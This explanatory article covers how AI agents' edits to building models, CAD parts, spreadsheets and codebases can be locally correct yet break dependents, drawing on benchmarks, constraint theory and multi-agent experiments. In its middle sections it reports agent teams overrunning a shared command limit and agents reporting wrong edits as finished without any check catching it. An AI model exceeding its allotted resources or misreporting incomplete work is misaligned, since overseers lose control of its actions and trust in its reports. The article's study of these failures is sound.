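# AI edits that are correct in one place and break the rest of a design

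## What a correct edit to an interdependent design requires

An interdependent design is an artifact whose parts constrain one another, such as a building model, a computer-aided design (CAD) model of a machine part, a spreadsheet or a codebase. AI agents now edit all of these. When a wall moves, the door in it has to move too, and when a function is renamed, every line of code that calls it has to use the new name. One part is a *dependent* of another if it must be changed or rechecked when the other changes. An edit is *locally correct* if it makes the requested change correctly at its target, even if it breaks other parts of the design.

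An AI agent is a language model that inspects and changes a file through tools or code, reads the results, and continues until it declares the task finished. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of building-model edits, uses a typical setup. Its agent has a single tool, which runs Python code on the loaded building file. The agent may call the tool up to 20 times, first to inspect the file and then to edit it, and only the file it saves at the end counts. When a person drags a wall on a screen, the design program can respond with knock-on changes, but a script that writes to a file gets only the knock-on changes that the file format itself provides.

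### What the software updates and what it leaves to the editor

A building information model records a building as objects labeled by what they represent, such as walls and slabs. The Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), maintained by the standards body buildingSMART, are an open format for exchanging these models between programs. Each wall, door or room in an IFC file is a typed object with its own geometry, placement and properties. Separate records, called relationships, connect the objects.

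Inserting a door into a wall takes two relationships, one between the wall and an opening and one between the opening and the door, according to buildingSMART's *IfcRelFillsElement*. The opening is a separate object, a void that software subtracts from the solid wall. Under buildingSMART's *IfcOpeningElement*, the opening should be positioned relative to the wall, so that it moves with the wall without a further edit. A room, by contrast, has its own placement and can have its own shape, according to buildingSMART's *IfcSpace*. Another relationship, the space boundary, links the room to a wall it meets, and any geometry the boundary has is defined in the room's coordinate system, according to buildingSMART's *IfcRelSpaceBoundary*. So when the wall moves, the room's outline and the boundary surface stay where they were until someone moves them.

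In Revit, Autodesk's program for building design, a room's dimensions update automatically when a wall that bounds it moves, as Autodesk's *About Rooms* explains. Autodesk's *Understanding parameters* gives the example of a door set at a fixed distance from a neighbouring partition, which keeps that distance when the partition moves. But Revit maintains only the relationships it has recorded. In *Revit 2021*, Flanagan drags a bedroom wall, and the attached walls move with it, enlarging both the bedroom and the bathroom. The double bed does not move, because the option that links furniture to a nearby wall is not switched on.

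Exporting to IFC leaves that machinery behind. Graphisoft's *Model View Definitions* describes one common kind of export, the IFC4 Reference View, as mainly one-directional, meaning that anyone who wants a change sends a request to the model's original author. The export also drops the connections between chained walls. Another variant, the Design Transfer View, supports editing of interconnected elements, but an agent that edits an IFC file directly will often have to make changes itself that the authoring program would have made automatically.

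A parametric CAD model stores a machine part as sketches with dimensions and geometric constraints, followed by operations such as extruding, cutting and rounding. The numbers that define these relationships are the parameters that, as Autodesk notes, give the method its name. When a parameter changes, the program solves the sketches again and replays the operations in order. Suppose a plate is 100 mm wide, with a hole 50 mm from its left edge. If an editor widens the plate to 120 mm, the part rebuilds without an error, but the hole stays 50 mm from the left edge and is now 10 mm off centre. If the designer had entered the position as half the width, the program would have moved the hole to 60 mm. The program maintains only the relationships that someone recorded, so the editor has to account for any that exist only in the designer's head or in a mating part in another file.

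A spreadsheet recalculates every formula that depends on a changed cell, directly or through other formulas, but it doesn't correct the formulas themselves. If a total adds up rows 2 to 13 and someone types a new item into row 14, the total doesn't include it. If an analyst typed a tax rate of 20% as a plain number into forty formulas, changing the rate in the assumptions sheet doesn't update any of them. The workbook shows no error in either case, so the editor has to find and fix these formulas.

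When an agent changes what happens inside a function in a codebase, every caller gets the new behaviour the next time it runs, whether or not the caller needs it. But if the agent changes how other code must call the function, say by adding a required argument, someone has to rewrite every call. In languages with strict type checking, the compiler lists the calls that no longer fit. In Python, an outdated call may go unnoticed until the program reaches it. Programmers therefore keep tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A test can reveal that a caller broke, but whoever made the edit still has to repair it.

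### Four conditions

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit IFC Building Models*, define a correct edit by four conditions that a program can test. They wrote the conditions for buildings and used them to grade and train agents, but the basic scheme is not specific to buildings. Each task has a specification, hidden from the agent, that names the target, the parts that may change, the requested change, and the dependents, each with a rule it must satisfy. Agents don't have to match a reference answer, so two can take quite different routes and both pass.

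*Validity* means that the edited file still loads, obeys its format and can be rebuilt or run. Zhang and colleagues compare the file with the one the agent received, so only new formatting errors count against the edit. The geometry of every object the edit touched must still build, and no object may be part of itself. One model broke this last rule by putting a storey inside itself. Validity is a low bar, because it does not cover overlapping walls, structural soundness or building regulations.

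*Intent* means that the requested change is present at the target. A wall that should move 0.25 m in one direction must end up within 2 cm of the intended position. Moving it 0.25 m the opposite way fails, as does adding two doors when the request was for one.

The *dependency* condition holds when every listed dependent has been updated as its rule requires. The rules apply to the finished model, so a door passes whether it moved automatically with its wall or the agent moved it. Some rules specify what the format leaves open. For example, IFC allows an opening to remain in a wall after its door is deleted, so a task that deletes a door must state whether to delete the opening too.

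*Preservation* means that nothing outside the set of parts allowed to change has changed. Write Θ for the set of parts that the edit added, removed or modified, and A for the allowed set, which takes in the target, the listed dependents, any other part the task permits to change, and any new part the task asks for. Preservation then requires

Θ \ A = ∅

or in words: take the allowed parts away from the changed parts, and nothing is left. An agent can violate this without ever naming the part it damages. IFC files often store one profile, the cross-section of a wall, and let several walls refer to it. Edit the profile to thicken one wall, and another wall on the far side of the building thickens as well.

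Zhang and colleagues add a clause for relationships, because deleting the record that ties a distant room to its wall alters neither object. The clause requires every relationship that the edit adds or removes to have at least one end in A. If a relationship meets this condition, preservation permits the change, and the dependency rules have to catch any damage. An agent can therefore delete the boundary between a room and the moved wall and still pass if the specification allows the room to change but gives no rule for it.

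With each condition scored 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, *strict success* is the product

s = v · i · d · p

where v stands for validity, i for intent, d for dependency and p for preservation. A single zero makes the whole product zero. An average would give 0.75 to an edit that moved the wall perfectly and left the rooms behind, which seems generous for a model that now contradicts itself.

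### A wall moves half a metre

For example, a plan has two rooms side by side, each 4 m long and 3 m deep between wall faces. They share a 3 m partition with a door in it. Each of the two long outer walls consists of two segments that stop at the partition, so four wall ends meet it. A user asks the AI to move the partition 0.5 m east. The move enlarges the west room from 12 to 13.5 square metres and shrinks the east room from 12 to 10.5.

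| Part | What has to happen | How it happens in an IFC file |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Moves 0.5 m east and still pierces the partition | By itself if its placement refers to the wall; otherwise the agent moves it |
| Door | Moves 0.5 m east and still fills the opening | By itself if its placement leads back to the wall; otherwise the agent moves it |
| Outlines of the two rooms | The edge at the partition moves 0.5 m east in each | The agent edits both |
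| Boundary surfaces between the rooms and the partition | Move onto the new wall faces | The agent edits both |
| Two wall ends on the west side | Lengthen by 0.5 m | The agent edits both |
| Two wall ends on the east side | Shorten by 0.5 m | The agent edits both |

A request to move one wall therefore changes nine objects: the partition, the opening, the door, two rooms and four neighbouring walls. If the agent moves only the partition, the edit passes the checks for validity, intent and preservation, the last because it changed only what it was allowed to change. It fails the dependency check because both rooms are off by half a metre and there is a half-metre gap at the western wall ends.

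Even that check can miss errors, because the rule for joined walls, as Zhang and colleagues define it, requires only that the gap to the moved wall has not grown. An agent that lengthens the western segments but does not shorten the eastern ones leaves two pairs of walls overlapping by half a metre. That edit would pass, because there is no gap and validity does not cover overlaps. The boundary surfaces along the long walls should also grow or shrink, but no rule for a moved wall tests their length.

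The agent must also update the recorded room areas. IFC has a standard place for a room's net floor area, which buildingSMART's *Qto_SpaceBaseQuantities* defines as usable area excluding columns, inner walls and similar elements. buildingSMART defines each such quantity by a name and a value, with an optional formula, but nothing in a file on disk evaluates the formula. Unless the agent rewrites the values, both rooms will still be listed at 12 square metres. Zhang and colleagues don't check these quantities, so an edit can achieve strict success with both areas wrong. The storey's total doesn't reveal the error either, since the correct areas, 13.5 and 10.5, add up to the same 24 as before. Under buildingSMART's rules, the figures for individual rooms take precedence when they disagree with the storey's, but here the outdated figures agree with it.

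Suppose a client requires every room to be at least 11 square metres. The agent makes every change in the table and also updates the recorded areas. Every dependent is now up to date, so s = 1, but the east room is half a square metre too small. The minimum is a *global constraint*, a condition on several parts together that no single part can satisfy. Here, the room's area depends on the positions of all its walls. If the agent had left the recorded area at 12, a program checking that value would have approved the room.

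No edit could have met both the client's minimum of 11 square metres and the intent condition. If the partition moves x metres, the east room keeps 3 × (4 − x) square metres, which is at least 11 only if x is at most a third of a metre. A move of 0.33 m would meet the minimum but fail the intent condition. Writing the minimum into the specification would expose this conflict but not resolve it. The agent should report that the request and the minimum are incompatible and let a person decide which to change.

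### Regressions and the tests that catch them

In software, a *regression* is something that worked before an edit and fails after it. The usual sign is a test that used to pass and now fails, so benchmarks that grade code changes commonly run two lists of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass after the edit, which shows that the requested change was made. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the edit, and a failure among them is a regression.

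Suppose a web shop has a function that returns an order's total in euros, and an agent has to make it return whole cents to fix a rounding error. A fail-to-pass test expects 1999 where the function used to return 19.99, and it passes after the agent makes the change. But the invoice code still prints the returned number as euros, so a customer who bought a book for €19.99 is billed €1,999. A pass-to-pass test on invoices would catch this if someone had written one.

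A correct edit should make some old tests fail. The shop presumably had a test that expected 19.99, and the request removes that behaviour. The test is also a dependent, so the agent should update it. Graders usually avoid penalising the agent for such failures by limiting the pass-to-pass list to tests that pass both before and after a known good solution is applied.

Fail-to-pass tests correspond fairly closely to the intent condition. Pass-to-pass tests partly cover both dependency and preservation, but they sample behaviour, whereas the building check compares objects one by one. An agent may rewrite half the codebase and still pass if the tested behaviour survives, so a test suite can accept an edit that causes harm no test covers. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is much stricter. It counts a wall outside the allowed set as modified even if the agent has only stored the same shape in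 a different way, so it can reject a harmless edit.

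## Why parts that each pass their checks can fail to fit together

Suppose five spacers sit side by side in a slot. The drawing gives each spacer a thickness of 20 mm, plus or minus 0.2 mm, and the slot takes a stack of 100 mm, plus or minus 0.5 mm. An inspector measures five spacers at 20.2 mm each and passes them all. Together they measure 101 mm, which is over the slot's 100.5 mm limit, so they don't fit. Engineers call this a tolerance stack. Measuring the spacers two at a time wouldn't have caught the problem, because two passing spacers can be off by at most 0.4 mm together, which is within the 0.5 mm allowance.

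Someone can measure the whole stack, or the designer can tighten each spacer's tolerance to 0.1 mm, so that five errors never add up to more than 0.5 mm. With the tighter tolerance, separate checks are enough, but the inspector will also reject spacers that would have fitted, such as a thick one next to a thin one. Under the original tolerance, only about one stack in twenty misses the slot's limits if the errors are independent and spread evenly over the permitted range. But errors in a design are often not independent. Five spacers from one badly set machine tend to err in the same direction, and an agent that copies a slightly wrong template five times repeats the same error in each copy.

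The inspector had no check for the slot's limit, which is a global constraint. A design can also be impossible even when every constraint has a check and can be met on its own.

### Three pipes and two levels

Three pipes run through a ceiling, and each crosses the other two. The ceiling has an upper and a lower level, and pipes that cross must run on different levels. Any two of the pipes can run on different levels, but the third must then share a level with one of them. In the textbook version, three variables each take one of two values, and all three must differ.

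An agent that repairs one clash at a time may never finish, because an edit that correctly fixes one clash can create another. Say pipes A and C are on the upper level and B is on the lower. A and C clash, so the agent lowers C, which now clashes with B. It then raises B, which clashes with A.

If A and C didn't cross, the agent could put A up, B down and C up. The constraints would then form a tree, which is a network with no loops. In a tree, a solver can set one variable and work outward. Each new variable has only one neighbour that already has a value, so the solver can always find a value that fits, as long as every value of one variable is compatible with at least one value of its neighbour. In the triangle of pipes, the last pipe has two neighbours with values, and there may be no value that fits both.

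*A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (Freuder, 1982) defines a measure called width. Each order of the variables has a largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable has, and the width is the smallest such number over all orders. A tree has width one and a triangle has width two. A solver never has to undo a choice if every consistent choice for a group of variables no larger than the width can be extended to any one further variable. In a tree, checking pairs is therefore enough.

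Database theorists reached a matching result for tables. Suppose each team on a project keeps a table of the combinations it would accept, one with columns A and B, another with columns B and C. Two tables agree if they list the same values in the columns they share. The collection is globally consistent if a single table with all the columns yields each team's table when the other columns are dropped. In *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983) studied when agreement between every pair of tables guarantees global consistency. As Atserias and Kolaitis restate the result, it does so exactly when the sets of columns are acyclic, which extends the tree condition to tables with any number of columns.

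*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) contrasts three tables with columns AB, BC and CD with three tables with columns AB, BC and AC. In the first case, the tables fit together whenever each pair agrees, because any row of the first table can be joined to a row of the second with the same B, and then to a row of the third with the same C. In the second case, pairwise agreement is not enough. In the pipes example, each of the three tables contains the same two rows, up–down and down–up. Every column lists both levels, so every pair of tables agrees, but no choice of levels for A, B and C matches a row in all three.

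A cycle removes the guarantee that the parts will fit together, but they still might. The same pipes fit if the ceiling has a third level. Checking somewhat larger groups of parts doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose ten parts form a ring, where nine of the links require neighbours to use the same screw thread and the tenth requires its two parts to use different ones. Any nine of these requirements can be met together, but all ten can't. For any larger fixed group size, a longer ring creates the same problem. A program can still find the contradiction quickly by following the links once around the ring.

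### Teams of agents that each keep to the rules

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) applies these results to AI agents that share a task. Heng works at a company, Tote AI, and the experiments test a kind of software that the paper recommends, called a *harness*. A harness is the program around a language model that selects what the model sees, runs its tool calls and controls which of them take effect. Heng promises to release the code and run records.

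Heng distinguishes two failures that can occur when each agent sees only part of a design. In one, two different designs look identical to the agents, so they can't tell which one they are working on. In the other, the agents' views agree wherever they overlap, but no design matches all of them.

The pipes are an example of the second failure. As Heng notes, pairwise checks miss the problem when agents compare what each considers possible, such as plans or ranges, but comparing the actual values they have committed to exposes it. This matters for editing because every pipe in a saved building model has one height, so a program that tests all three crossings on that file will find a clash, whatever loops the design contains. The danger is greater while engineers are still agreeing on ranges, or when structure, ducts and pipes are in separate models that nobody has combined. The spacers would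 pass the checks even in a finished file if no check added up their thicknesses.

Loops also cause trouble when agents translate between formats. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of the same beam. The first converts 1 m to 1000 mm. The second converts that to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. The third converts back to metres and gets 1.016 m. A factor of 25 looks plausible on its own, and the 16 mm error appears only when someone compares the final length with the original. A network with V agents, E translations and c separate groups needs E − V + c such comparisons, so three agents in a triangle need one.

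A shared budget fails in the same way as the spacers. If two agents share a budget of 10 and neither has spent anything, each can decide to spend 6 without breaking any rule it can check. Heng tested this on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together. The team could run 20 commands in total. Heng used one language model, gpt-6-sol, and ran the budget task five times in each condition.

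Ordinary teams exceeded the 20-command limit in all 5 runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but they still exceeded the limit in 4 of 5 runs. No run exceeded it when the harness refused the twenty-first command. A working counter guarantees this, so the result with the visible count is more informative. Teams made about as much progress on the task with the limit enforced as without it.

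Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also kept every run within the limit, as the tighter tolerance did for the spacers. A single agent with a matched budget never went over either. That suggests the division of work caused the overruns, although Heng treats the single agent as a reference, not a controlled comparison. With five runs per condition, the difference between 4 overruns and 0 is statistically significant (p = 0.024, one-sided), but the rates are very uncertain.

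In an earlier round of 27 runs, Heng's harness made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the shell commands the teams issued. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands, against a limit of 20. A program makes the same mistake when it checks a room's recorded area and that record is out of date.

Heng's experiment on merging had more tasks. Agents had to decide which terms in several formal vocabularies about academic conferences meant the same thing. A chain of "same as" links can lead from one vocabulary through others and back to a different term in the first, which merges two distinct terms. Heng built 60 tasks from real vocabularies, 40 with such a conflict and 20 without.

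An agent that saw all the candidate links resolved every conflict. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies and the harness merged their answers, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 tasks (22.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 38%). Checking each pair separately flagged none of the tasks, while checking the whole network flagged those nine and no others.

The repair went less well. The harness sent each conflict to every agent whose links were involved, and each agent dropped its own link, although dropping one would have been enough. The agents removed 47 links to settle nine conflicts, and accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774 on a standard score. A design team could easily make the same mistake if several agents each moved their own part in response to the same clash.

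For these 40 tasks, Heng picked real material that contained a conflict, so the tasks don't show how common such conflicts are. A separate count of public data gives some idea. Of 45 complete networks of links that matching programs produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained a collision that no pairwise check could detect.

The study closest to engineering design used no AI agents. Heng took a standard test problem for a supersonic business jet, in which separate programs calculate structure, aerodynamics, propulsion and mission, and three of them depend on each other in a cycle. In 86 cases, Heng stopped the calculation after one or three passes, and every time the structure suited a lift that the aerodynamics no longer produced. After one pass, the aircraft's range was off by about 0.5%. Repeating the calculations until the numbers settled brought all 86 cases into agreement, but took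 about nine times as much computation as a single pass. Heng's harness did no better than this ordinary engineering method.

### When two designs look the same

The other failure happens when the agent is missing a fact. In the earlier example, the plate was widened from 100 to 120 mm and its hole is still 50 mm from the left edge. The plate's file is the same whether the designer wanted the hole in the centre or needed it to meet a bolt on another part, 50 mm from the same edge. The agent should move the hole to 60 mm in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

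Heng's observation-aliasing theorem gives the general condition. Let x be a possible state of the world, Ω(x) what the agent observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that would be valid there. Suppose the states x₁, x₂, … all produce the same observation. An agent can guarantee a valid action only if

C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

or in words: at least one action is valid in all of them. If this holds for every possible observation, a policy exists that is always valid.

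An agent that sees the same thing in several states does the same thing in all of them, so its action is always valid only if it belongs to every state's set of valid actions. If the sets for each observation share an action, the agent can choose that action whenever it makes the observation. For the plate, one set contains only "move the hole to 60" and the other only "leave it at 50", so no action is valid in both states.

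Guessing helps up to a point. Suppose k states look the same to the agent and each needs a different action. The agent picks each action with the same probability in every state. No action is valid in two states, so its chances of success across the k states add up to at most 1, and in at least one state the chance is at most 1/k (one half for the plate). Adding agents that only talk among themselves doesn't raise this bound, because their messages depend only on what they have already seen. Guessing can do better if the valid actions partly overlap. For example, if three states accept a or b, b or c, and a or c, an agent that picks a, b or c with equal probability succeeds two times in three.

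Heng acknowledges that the idea is old in both machine learning and distributed computing. How much the theorem rules out depends heavily on which actions count as valid. If the agent may stop and ask the designer, that action is valid in both versions of the plate, so the obstacle disappears. Asking takes some time and requires someone to answer.

To test the theorem, Heng wrote 40 tasks, each with a log of 60 events in which three teams changed, reverted and reapplied one shared setting. The agent had to name the current version. When the last event was visible, it solved all 40 tasks in every condition. When Heng hid that event, three answers fitted the log equally well, so guessing should get about 13 of the 40 right.

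| What the agent had | Tasks solved with the last event hidden |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that could not show the event | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that could show the event | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the first four rows is significantly above chance, as the theorem implies, so the real test of the agent is in the last two rows. There the agent was given the fact or a way to get it, and used it every time. When the event was hidden, the agent's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, which a harness could use as a signal to stop and ask.

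Heng repeated the test with 80 new tasks on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without that information, Opus solved between 13 and 21 and Haiku at most 6, both below the 27 or so expected from guessing. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing. An agent that did the same would probably leave the hole at 50 mm and report the plate as finished.

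### When the agent can look

An agent that edits a design can usually look for what it doesn't know. In BIM-Edit, for example, agents can run code on the building file. Heng extends the theorem to show that an agent with a limited number of queries can guarantee a valid action if and only if some sequence of queries separates the possible states into groups, with at least one action that is valid for every state in a group. For the plate, opening the file of the part that carries the bolt may show which edit is valid. If only the designer knows why the hole is where it is, searching the files won't help.

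When a dependency is recorded somewhere the agent can read, the theorem places little limit on the agent. A correct procedure exists, but the agent can still fail to look in the right place at the right time. It can use a dependency graph, which records the parts that depend on each other, to find where to look.

Heng also tested agents on customer-service tasks for a phone company. In some tasks, a figure changed after the agent read it but before it acted. With no guard, the agent acted on the old figure in all 10 runs. Checks on the company's current data didn't stop it because each action still complied with policy. A harness that recorded which version of each fact the agent had read prevented all 10 errors. But in two other tasks, the agent reread a changed fact unprompted. Heng introduced these changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often agents would encounter them.

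Coding agents face the same difficulty when they work in parallel. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of coding requests for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In 85 of the pairs, the two requests call for conflicting changes to the same code, but a solution that satisfies both exists. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62% of the conflicting pairs it attempted, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 16%.

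Letting the two agents exchange messages raised this only to 20–32%, depending on the setup. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's request word for word and told them to solve both together, the agents solved 56%. In the ordinary messaging setups, each agent could have asked the other for the same information, but agents often read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. Taking turns also worked better than messaging. The agents solved 54% when the second started from the first one's finished code.

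In 58% of the failures on conflicting pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. Nearly all of these failures produced a merge conflict, a warning from the version-control system that two edits overlap. But when the requests involved different code and a shared interface, in 53% of failures the edits merged without a conflict and then broke because the two halves used different names, arguments or data formats.

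*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of such a silent failure. One agent adds a cache to a price service. The cache stores prices the service has already looked up, and the service clears a stored price when someone updates it. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge cleanly. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service keeps returning the cached 100.

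Xia and colleagues measure failures like this by counting only the tests that pass with each change alone and fail with both together. One set of their tasks used 12 real functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed how each function worked while an agent wrote code that relied on the old version. The combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate message describing the change, it recovered in 89 of 108 runs.

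In tests on 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted, two changes that passed separately failed when merged in only one of 834 runs. The first count was much higher, mostly because of a grading error. Each separate change was run against only one task's tests, while the merged code was run against both tasks' tests, so a change that already broke the other task's test looked harmless until the merge. The corrected figure probably understates the risk for agents working without review, since Django's developers may have resolved many conflicts before accepting the changes. It also covers only two changes at a time, and three can fail together even when every pair works.

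## Finding what an edit affects

Before an agent changes a part, it needs to know which other parts the change could affect. *Impact analysis* lists them. A program records the dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each part to every part that depends on it. It marks the parts that the edit changes, then follows the arrows to their dependents, and to the dependents of those, until it finds no new parts. The parts it reaches are the *descendants* of the change. The agent rechecks each of them and repairs any that no longer fit.

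### What the graph guarantees

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, prove what this procedure achieves. Their subject is how agents store and revise what they know, but the proof applies to any set of dependent parts. They separate sources, such as a client's requirements, from artifacts, which depend on sources or on other artifacts. Each artifact has a check that looks only at its own value and at its recorded parents, the parts it directly depends on. Let C be the sources that have just changed, D the artifacts that were already failing their checks, and V the set of all artifacts. The agent may then edit

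S = Desc*(C ∪ D) ∩ V

where Desc* means the listed parts together with all their descendants. If the agent changes no artifact outside S, every artifact outside S still passes its check. If every artifact inside S passes too, the whole design passes.

Any artifact outside S still passes its check after the edit. It was passing before, since otherwise it would belong to D, the set of artifacts that were already failing. Its own value and its parents are unchanged, because any child of a changed part is a descendant and would be in S. The check therefore gets the same inputs and returns the same result. If S did not include D, the agent would never be allowed to repair an artifact that was broken by an earlier edit and doesn't descend from anything in the current one.

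The guarantee covers only conditions that have a check. In the earlier example of five spacers in a slot, the slot's limit needs its own node, with an arrow from each spacer. Following the arrows from any changed spacer then leads to the limit.

It also requires the graph to contain every real dependency. Unnecessary arrows only enlarge S and add some rechecking, but a single missing arrow can void the guarantee.

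### One missing arrow

Suppose a designer widens the 100 mm plate to 120 mm, and its hole should be in the centre. A bolt on a separate bracket passes through the hole, and a drilling jig for the bracket copies the bolt's position. The plate also has a cover, and the cover has a box. The graph has an arrow for every dependency except the one from the hole to the bolt.

| Part | Rule | Before (mm) | Correct after (mm) | With the arrow missing (mm) |
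|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | Half the plate's width | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Bolt | Same position as the hole | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Drilling jig | Same position as the bolt | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Cover | Plate's width plus 4 | 104 | 124 | 124 |
| Box | Cover's width plus 10 | 114 | 134 | 134 |

One missing arrow makes the search miss both the bolt and the jig. The graph contains the arrow from the bolt to the jig, but the search never reaches the bolt to follow it. A checker that relies on the same graph will pass the result, because the jig matches the bolt and the checker doesn't compare the bolt with the hole. This is a *silent miss*, where the agent reports a wrong edit as finished and no check catches the error.

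Lin and colleagues saw the same thing when a language model drew the graph. They wrote six small workspaces, each with four linked projects and 12 to 14 items to keep consistent, and had the model DeepSeek Flash record the dependencies of each workspace three times. It found 414 of 426 arrows and invented none. The 12 it missed were all in one workspace, where it left out the same four each time. As a result, two of that workspace's twelve items went out of date but were outside the set the agent was allowed to edit. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, got only those two items wrong on its first attempt. DeepSeek got them wrong too, along with two items it could edit.

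In the other five workspaces, where the graph was complete, the restriction helped DeepSeek, the weaker editor. DeepSeek finished all 15 runs without an error when it could edit only the descendants, but left 12.6% of the items wrong when it could edit everything and reviewed its own work. GLM made no errors with full access, so the restriction could only make its results worse.

GLM recovered from the missing arrows with the help of a separate checker, which could test every item because it didn't rely on DeepSeek's graph. The checker's failure reports brought the two hidden items into the editable set. DeepSeek also received such reports but still left an average of four of the twelve items wrong.

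### Aircraft parts and test suites

Mechanical engineers were predicting knock-on changes long before AI agents began editing designs. Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in *Heuristics for Change Prediction*, explain that this is hard because designers lack an overview of the product and overlook hidden dependencies between components. One remedy is a *design structure matrix*, a square table with the same components down the side and along the top. A mark in a cell means that a change to the component at the top can spread to the one at the side. Flanagan, Eckert and colleagues (2003), in *A Functional Analysis of Change Propagation*, derived such a matrix from how a product's form and function interact, to reveal connections that designers could otherwise ignore.

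Clarkson, Simons and Eckert built their Change Prediction Method, published in 2004, on these matrices. Engineers replace each mark with two estimates, the likelihood that a change will spread and the amount of rework if it does. The method then combines the direct and indirect routes. Suppose a change to a pump has a 30% chance of spreading directly to a bracket and a 50% chance of spreading to a pipe, and a change to the pipe has a 40% chance of spreading to the bracket. The indirect route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the routes are independent, the overall likelihood is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, compared with 0.3 for the direct route alone. Engineers can use this result to decide where to look first, but not to establish that the remaining components are safe.

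Programmers also need to find what a change affects, because running every test after every change can take too long. *Regression test selection* picks out the tests that a change could affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes two older approaches. Chianti, a tool for Java programs, compares a program's call graph (which methods call which) before and after a change. The other approach records which files each test opens as it runs. Both were meant to save testing time, but Alonso and colleagues use the same idea to tell an agent which tests to run before it submits its change.

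### TDAD: a map from code to tests

TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development) reads a Python codebase and builds a graph whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. The edges represent five relationships: a file contains a function or class, a function calls another, a file imports another, a class inherits from another, and a test exercises a function or class.

The parser can read most of these edges from the code, but it has to guess which code a test exercises. It first looks for a matching file name, pairing `test_foo.py` with `foo.py`. If that fails, it shortens the test file's name until something matches. If several files match, it picks the one in the nearest directory.

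When files change, TDAD looks for affected tests by four routes and scores each test it finds:

score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c

Here w is a weight for the type of route and c is the confidence in the link. The default settings give the following scores.

| How the test is linked to the change | w | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.965 |
| It depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
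| It reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| It imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If TDAD finds a test by several routes, it keeps the test's highest score. Scores of at least 0.8 count as high and scores below 0.5 as low, and TDAD selects at most 50 tests by default. The cap and the three-call limit keep the list manageable, but either can exclude an affected test, so TDAD lacks the guarantee that Lin and colleagues proved. The constants were set by hand, and an automated tuning loop later adjusted them.

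The agent gets a text file, the test map, instead of the graph. Each line of the map links a source file to its test files. The agent also gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them and repair any failures. Shortening the instructions from 107 lines raised the share of issues solved from 12% to 50%, though on only ten tasks.

For the main experiment, Alonso and colleagues tested the agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real issues from Python projects. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they quantised (stored its weights at lower precision) to fit on consumer hardware. One version had the default instructions, another was told to write tests first, and a third had both that instruction and the test map.

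| | Default | Test-first instructions | Test-first with test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of those tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every such test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With the map, the agent broke 72% fewer tests. When it was told to work test-first but had no map, it broke more tests than when it was given no such instruction. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions left less room for useful code in the model's context, and that the agent attempted more ambitious fixes without knowing which tests were at risk.

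But the share of patches that broke something did not fall. It was 26 of 86 by default and 25 of 74 with the map (33.8%, slightly above the published figure). Alonso and colleagues prefer to count tests because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test. That is reasonable, but it means a few very damaging patches determine the result. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12. On another, the default agent broke all 80 and the agent with the map produced no patch. Without these two tasks, the default agent broke 160 tests and the agent with the map broke 143, or about 1.8% and 1.7% of the tests run. The increase under test-first instructions is also concentrated in a few tasks, with four accounting for 683 of the 799 failures.

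Alonso and colleagues also argue that the agent with the map held back when it saw a high risk, which would explain why it produced fewer patches. But the agent with test-first instructions and no map produced almost as few, so the instructions may be the cause.

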